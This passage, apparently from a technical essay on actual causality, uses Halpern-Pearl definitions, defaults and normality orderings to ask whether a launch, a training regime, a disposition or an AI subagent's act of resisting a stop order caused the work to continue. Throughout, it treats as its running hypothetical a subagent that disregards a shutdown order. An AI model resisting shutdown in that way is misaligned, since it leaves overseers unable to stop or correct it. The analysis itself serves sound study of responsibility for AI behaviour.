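- $(L=1,\, D=1,\, G=0,\, R=0,\, H=0)$, where a subagent disposed to resist gives way;
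- $(L=1,\, D=0,\, G=0,\, R=0,\, H=0)$, where the subagent has a different disposition and obeys.

The first witness violates the equation for $R$, so it is less normal than the actual world. The second is also the witness for the disposition, and it meets the normality requirement if $D = 1$ is atypical. The act is therefore a cause in the same four settings as the disposition and ties with it.

Under the modified definition, $D$ must stay at its actual value of 1, so only the first witness remains. The act of resisting is then not a cause in any of the eight settings. In four of them, the disposition to resist caused the work to continue but the act did not. This is as odd as the result that Bob's malice caused the fire but his throw did not.

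If a rule against resisting makes $R = 0$ the default regardless of the disposition, the act is a cause in all eight settings under both definitions. If the modeller instead drops the requirement and only grades causes, the act always counts as a cause under the modified definition, but it ranks below the disposition if the disposition is atypical and is incomparable with it otherwise.

Two other remedies keep the usual defaults and let the act pass in some settings, but fewer than eight. One is Halpern's later test, which compares sets of contexts instead of single worlds. The contexts without resistance and without continued work include some with no launch and some with an obedient subagent. If a set is as normal as its most normal member, the act passes in the six settings where the launch or the disposition is atypical.

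The other remedy changes what it means to suppose that the subagent did not resist. An intervention on $R$ leaves everything upstream unchanged, but people often reason that if the subagent had not resisted, that would have been because it was a different kind of subagent. Philosophers call this backtracking. Halpern and Pass restate the modified definition so that it works with any theory of counterfactuals, including those that permit backtracking, but they do not include a normality ordering. If we add the normality requirement and allow backtracking both to a different disposition and to no launch, the act is a cause in the same six settings.

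### Whether the work depends directly on the launch

The equation for $H$ seems to contain a redundancy. The subagent can resist only if the principal has launched it, so $R = 1$ already implies $L = 1$. A tidy modeller might therefore remove $L$ and write

$$H = \min(R,\, 1 - G).$$

This gives the same outcome as before in every context, and the verdicts on the three root variables do not change. But the verdict on the act changes under the 2005 definition.

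With the shorter equation, the work continues whenever $R$ is 1 and $G$ is 0, whatever the values of $L$ and $D$. The modeller may therefore change $L$ as well as $D$ when looking for a witness for the act. The table shows the results. Each row covers two of the eight settings because the default for $G$ does not affect the results.

| Default for $L$ | Default for $D$ | Act under the 2005 definition, with $L$ in the equation | Act under the 2005 definition, without $L$ | Act under the modified definition, either equation |
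|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Cause, tied with the disposition | Cause, ahead of the launch and the disposition | Not a cause |
| 0 | 1 | Not a cause | Cause, tied with the launch | Not a cause |
| 1 | 0 | Cause, tied with the disposition | Cause, tied with the disposition | Not a cause |
| 1 | 1 | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |

The act is now a cause in six settings instead of four. The first row changes most. If the launch and the disposition are both atypical, the act's best witness is a world with no launch and no disposition to resist. As with Anne and Bob, the launch's witness must keep the disposition, and the disposition's witness must keep the launch. Each of these witnesses contains one atypical condition that the act's witness lacks, so the act outranks both the launch and the disposition, whichever the modeller considers worse.

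This is the ranking one would expect from the doctrine of intervening acts, and it requires no scale of guilt. The result would be useful if the shorter equation were correct.

The same sensitivity appears in fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to break a system's failure down into combinations of smaller failures. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, use the example of a lock in Utrecht where an underwater camera lets the public ring a doorbell for migrating fish. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the lock operator fail to act. They prove that two fault trees can give the same result for every combination of basic failures and still have different actual causes. They call this "a feature rather than a bug", because an intermediate event is something real that one could intervene on.

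The subagent model is also a fault tree if we treat the principal's failure to stop the subagent as a basic failure. The two equations for $H$ give equivalent trees, but the launch feeds into two events in one tree and only one event in the other. Caltais and colleagues also find that, in fault trees, the modified definition's verdicts depend only on which combinations of basic failures bring the system down. This fits the last column of the table, which is the same for both equations.

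### Can a subagent resist if nobody launched it?

The two equations disagree only when $L = 0$, $R = 1$ and $G = 0$, where the subagent resists although nobody has launched it. The original equation implies that the work does not continue, and the shorter one implies that it does. Under the shorter equation, the act's better witness is an ordinary world in which nothing has been launched and nothing resists. Only clause (b) involves the strange case, because it requires the work to continue if the modeller removes the launch and keeps the resistance.

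Halpern and Hitchcock advise that the values of different variables should not correspond to logically related events. For example, if one variable represents Martha saying "hello" and another represents her saying it loudly, a modeller could set the first to 0 and the second to 1, but this intervention is meaningless. An unlaunched subagent that resists seems meaningless in much the same way. If "resists" means that a running subagent disobeys, then $L$ and $R$ should not both be in the model, and neither equation for $H$ is more correct than the other in the impossible case.

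They also warn about variables whose values presuppose that some event occurred. Suppose a variable is 1 if Jones dies shortly before his eightieth birthday and 0 if he lives on. Both values presuppose that Jones was born, so a model with this variable cannot represent his birth as a cause of his death. Similarly, if $H = 0$ means that the work stopped when someone ordered it to, both values of $H$ presuppose that work was under way. If only the subagent could have been doing that work, the launch cannot be a cause of the work continuing, whatever the defaults are. The base model avoids this by letting $H = 0$ also cover the case where the work never started.

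Redefining $R$ solves the problem. In another of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, an engineer's switch sends a train to the station by the left track instead of the right one. The train can't be on both tracks, so variables for whether it is on each track are not independent. They recommend variables for whether each track is blocked, which an investigator can set separately. Similarly, $R$ could stand for whether something prevents the stop order from taking effect. Someone could block the order even with no subagent running, so $L = 0$, $R = 1$ becomes possible.

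Which equation is right is then a question of fact. If only the subagent can do the work, there is no work to continue when the order is blocked and there is no subagent, so $L$ belongs in the equation. If another program would continue the work after the order was blocked, the shorter equation is correct. In the story as told, the subagent does the work, so the original equation is better, and the act does not outrank the launch and the disposition.

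Halpern and Pearl's published definition, however, allowed a modeller to label some contingencies too far-fetched to consider. If clause (b) skips the case where the subagent resists without having been launched, the original equation gives the same six verdicts as the shorter one. The verdict therefore depends on whether an impossible case counts against a witness or is ignored. Halpern later replaced the labelling of far-fetched contingencies with the normality ordering because of problems with it.

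### Training as a cause of the disposition

So far the disposition has been a root variable, as though it were the subagent's own contribution. But a developer trained the subagent. Let $T$ be 1 if the training was of a kind that produces resistance to stop orders, and let

$$D = T.$$

The training is now the root variable, and the disposition typically obeys its equation. To show under the 2005 definition that the disposition was a cause, the modeller can set $D$ to 0 and leave $T$ at 1, but that violates the equation. The alternative is to set both to 0, which obeys every equation and is more normal than the actual world only if $T = 1$ is atypical. The verdict on the disposition therefore depends on the default for the training:

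| Default for $D$ before adding $T$ | Default for $T$ | Disposition a cause before? | Disposition a cause after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes, tied with the training |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 0 | No | Yes, tied with the training |
| 1 | 1 | No | No |

In the second row, resistance is unusual among subagents in general, but the training was standard for the developer and this subagent turned out as one would expect from it. The result for the act of resisting changes in the same way, because its best witness also has to remove the training. Under the modified definition, once $T$ is in the model, the disposition is not a cause in any row unless the modeller makes $D = 0$ the default regardless of the training.

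The subagent is the same in both models. Its disposition always had causes, but the first model left them in the context. The apparent free choice was only a root variable, and it stops being one once the modeller adds whatever determined it. Similarly, if Bob became malicious through an ordinary upbringing, a modeller who adds the upbringing can stop his malice from counting as a cause of the fire.

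In law, by contrast, Hart and Honoré's choice principle applies to a free act even though the person who acts has a history and reasons. A modeller can reproduce this by always leaving the causes of such acts out of the model, so that the acts stay root variables. But the modeller has then used the choice principle to build the model, so the model can't be evidence for the principle.

A modeller who thinks training rarely settles everything could add a variable $C$, which is 1 if the subagent, having had this training, settles on resisting, and set $D = \min(T, C)$. The disposition is then a cause under the 2005 definition if either the training or the settling is atypical, so it can be a cause even after routine training. This restores something like a choice, but $C$ is another root variable, and another modeller could add whatever determined it.

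### One system instead of two

A company may describe a principal and its subagents as a single product. Let $O$ be 1 if the combined system disregards the stop order, and let

$$H = O.$$

The model now includes neither an earlier launch nor later resistance, so it contains no intervening act. The system's disregarding the order is the cause if doing so is atypical, and there is no cause if it is typical, so there are never two causes to rank.

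Merging the two systems can also change which norms apply. A rule that AI systems must accept shutdown did not settle the defaults for $L$ and $G$, but the combined system has plainly broken it. Even if the launch, the disposition and the failure to stop the subagent are all typical, and therefore not causes, the combined system's disregard of the shutdown order is a cause, because the rule forbids it.

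The choice between modelling a principal and its subagent as one system or two need not be arbitrary. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a model of the broken bottle with a single variable that is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does. This model leaves out the possibilities that both rocks hit or neither does, and it cannot represent the shattering's dependence on Suzy's throw. A merged model of the principal and subagent has a similar fault if an operator can shut down the subagent and leave the principal running, because it cannot represent that intervention. If the principal and subagent run in one process with one off switch, merging them loses much less.

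The values a variable needs also depend on the other outcomes in the model. In one of their examples, a homeowner's front door is stuck and opens only if he pushes hard. A variable with two values, for a hard push or no hard push, is enough. But if any push sets off a burglar alarm, the variable needs a third value for an ordinary push. Similarly, $O$ may be enough to explain why the work continued but not why the principal then launched five more subagents.

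### Advice on choosing variables

Halpern and Hitchcock do not think there is a uniquely correct set of variables. They propose to judge a set by whether its equations give inaccurate, misleading or incomplete predictions about observations and interventions. Some disputes are easier to settle this way than by asking which events are "real". For example, philosophers have debated whether a hard push on a door is one event or several, which Halpern and Hitchcock call a pseudoproblem.

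A variable's range should include the alternatives that the story depends on. In one example, a sergeant and a major both order soldiers to march, and the soldiers would obey the major if the orders conflicted. If each officer can only order a march or say nothing, the orders never conflict, and the equations can't express whose order takes priority. Each officer's variable needs a third value for some other order. The subagent may also have received conflicting orders, one from the principal to finish the task and one from someone else to stop. A model that leaves the stop order in the context can't represent which instruction had priority. An investigator who thinks the subagent obeyed the wrong instruction would need a variable for each instruction, with the values "stop" and "continue".

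The model also needs a variable that distinguishes one explanation from its rival. A lawyer arguing that one gunman rather than another killed the victim might point to the side on which the bullet entered. If the rival explanation for why the subagent kept working is that the stop order got lost, the model needs a variable for whether the subagent received the order. Without one, the model cannot distinguish disobedience from a broken connection, even with a correct definition and sensible defaults.

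A modeller has to decide when to stop adding variables. In 2010, Halpern and Hitchcock suggested that new variables would not affect the verdict unless they changed the pattern of paths through the model. Adding a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire only lengthens a path, whereas adding the two rocks' hits creates a new path from Suzy's throw to the bottle. They offered this as an intuition about the definition without defaults, and it does not hold when defaults matter. The training variable only extends the path back from the disposition, yet it changed the verdict in two of four rows.

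They also asked whether a verdict might switch back and forth as the model grew. If it did, a lawyer could fairly object to an opponent's choice of where to stop expanding the model.

### How far added variables can change a verdict

Halpern answered the question a few years later. He considers only conservative additions, which leave the relations among the old variables intact. The new model contains all the old model's variables and has the same outside factors. Each old variable takes the same value in both models, in every context and for every setting of all the other old variables.

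Halpern proves that, without normality, the verdict can keep alternating for ever as variables are added. For example, suppose that the principal writes a log entry ($A = 1$) and the work continues ($B = 1$), but the two events are unrelated. The log entry is then not a cause of the work continuing. The modeller can now add a variable $X$, which is actually 1, and specify that the work would stop if $X$ were 0 and the log entry were missing. $X = 0$ could represent an obscure fault that nobody has ever seen. Under the 2005 definition, the log entry is now a cause, because the work depends on it when $X$ is set to 0.

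Next add $Y$, with $Y = X$. The work now stops without the log entry only if $X$ and $Y$ are both 0, and it stops with the log entry if $X$ and $Y$ differ. As long as $Y$ obeys its equation, nothing has changed. But clause (b) tests what happens if $Y$ is 0 while $X$ keeps its actual value of 1. The work stops although the log entry is present, so the log entry is no longer a cause. A further pair of variables makes it a cause and then a non-cause again, and so on without end. (Under the modified definition, the first step makes the log entry only part of a cause, since $X$ must stay at 1 unless it belongs to the candidate cause.)

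Every change from non-cause to cause in this construction relies on a new variable's taking a strange value. Halpern therefore adds two conditions about normality. Write $s_{\vec{u}}$ for the actual world. The first condition is that the new ordering agrees with the old one about the old variables: for every context and every setting of some of the old variables, the resulting world is at least as normal as that context's actual world in the new model if and only if it is in the old one. The second concerns each new variable $V$:

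$$\text{if } V \text{ departs in } s \text{ from the value its equation gives in } \vec{u}, \text{ then } s \not\succeq s_{\vec{u}}.$$

Under these conditions, a single event that is not a cause in the old model is not a cause in the new one. Additions can turn a cause into a non-cause, but later additions cannot turn it back into a cause. The proof is for the 2005 definition with the normality requirement.

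The result is slightly weaker for joint causes. Halpern gives an example with a vote and two scanners that record it. At first, one scanner's record is a cause of the candidate's victory by itself, so the two records together are not a minimal cause. Adding a variable stops the single records from being causes, so the pair becomes one. Adding another variable stops the pair from being a cause. A set of events can therefore become a joint cause and then stop being one as variables are added, but after that it cannot become a joint cause again.

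Halpern admits that the condition on new variables is strong. For a new root variable, the equation in the actual context gives its actual value, so the condition requires that no world with a different value be at least as normal as the actual world. In effect, whatever the new variable describes must have been normal. He thinks this is often reasonable, because people tend not to mention, or even notice, things they expect.

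Few of the changes to the subagent model meet these conditions:

- Switching from the 2005 to the modified definition adds no variable, and the theorem compares models under one definition.
- Removing $L$ from the equation for $H$ is not conservative. With $L = 0$, $R = 1$ and $G = 0$, the two models give $H$ different values.
- Adding the training is conservative as far as the equations go. If the disposition and the training are both typical, the conditions hold in the actual context, which is the only one Halpern's proof needs, and the disposition remains a non-cause. If the training is atypical, the condition on new variables fails. The third row of the training table shows the result, a non-cause that becomes a cause.
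- Merging the two systems removes variables. One can reverse the change by keeping $O$ and adding the others, with $O = \min(L, R, 1 - G)$. The theorem then protects a verdict that $O = 1$ is not a cause only if the launch, the disposition and the failure to stop the subagent are all typical.

The theorem thus shows that further unremarkable facts won't overturn a verdict of "not a cause", but the verdict could still change if something unusual, such as reckless training, turns out to lie behind the event, which is what an opponent in court would look for.

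Adding variables can sometimes correct a wrong verdict without changing the definition. Halpern shows that if the 2001 definition wrongly counts an event as a cause and the 2005 definition does not, some conservative addition of variables makes the 2001 definition give the right answer too. These variables can be unnatural, and he could not find a useful limit on how many might be needed. He knows of no similar theorem for normality, and suspects that a normality ordering can handle some cases that no number of extra variables can.

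### Programs that search for causes

The subagent model has five yes-or-no variables, so it has only 32 worlds and its verdicts can be checked by hand. Checking a real system with many subagents would take a program. Recent programs can find actual causes in larger models, but the published methods do not include a normality ordering.

*Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) presents approximate methods for finding causes under the modified definition. The basic method tests small sets of changes and extends the most promising ones. An "oracle", which can be a simulator, determines whether a set of changes removes the outcome. A second method works backwards from the outcome through a graph showing which variables depend directly on which others. On a standard security model with ten attackers, it found every cause in about 1.2 seconds.

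In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) give an exact method and prove that it finds all the causes and nothing else. It also works backwards, calculating which combinations of values are compatible with the outcome's absence. They tested it on random models with up to 15 variables, but it ran out of memory on their machine with 16. Caltais and colleagues provide algorithms for fault trees under the 2001 and modified definitions, and leave fast algorithms for the 2005 definition to future work.

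The exact method would return four causes of the subagent's continued work: the launch, the disposition, the failure to stop the subagent and the act of resisting. Deleting the causes that fail the normality requirement works in this case, but in other cases it can miss a cause. Once these programs find that an event is a cause, they stop checking larger sets that contain it. If that event then fails the requirement, a larger set may become a cause, as the two children's throws did when Suzy's throw alone was disqualified, but the program will not have checked that set.

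It would be better to put the normality requirement inside the search. Reyd and colleagues point out that their oracle could be adapted to definitions that take account of normality. It would then accept a set of changes only if the outcome disappears and the resulting world is at least as normal as the actual one. Grading causes would take more work, because it needs the best witness for each cause and not just any witness. Steering the search towards better causes may not help, since Reyd and colleagues' program became worse at finding any cause when they made it favour changes that disturbed the system less.

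Their experiments are also relevant to the doubtful link between the launch and the outcome. When the graph lacked one real dependence, the backward search found the complete set of causes in only 40% of the random test models. When the graph contained one or two superfluous dependences, the search took longer but still found every cause. With this program, a modeller who is unsure whether one variable directly affects another therefore does less harm by including the dependence than by leaving it out.

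The choice of definition would matter more for the subagent. Woydt and colleagues use the modified definition partly because holding side variables at their actual values lets them replace a search with a single lookup, which the 2005 definition does not allow in general. But a program that combined the modified definition with the normality requirement would report the resistance as a cause only if its user had also made obedience the default for a subagent disposed to resist.
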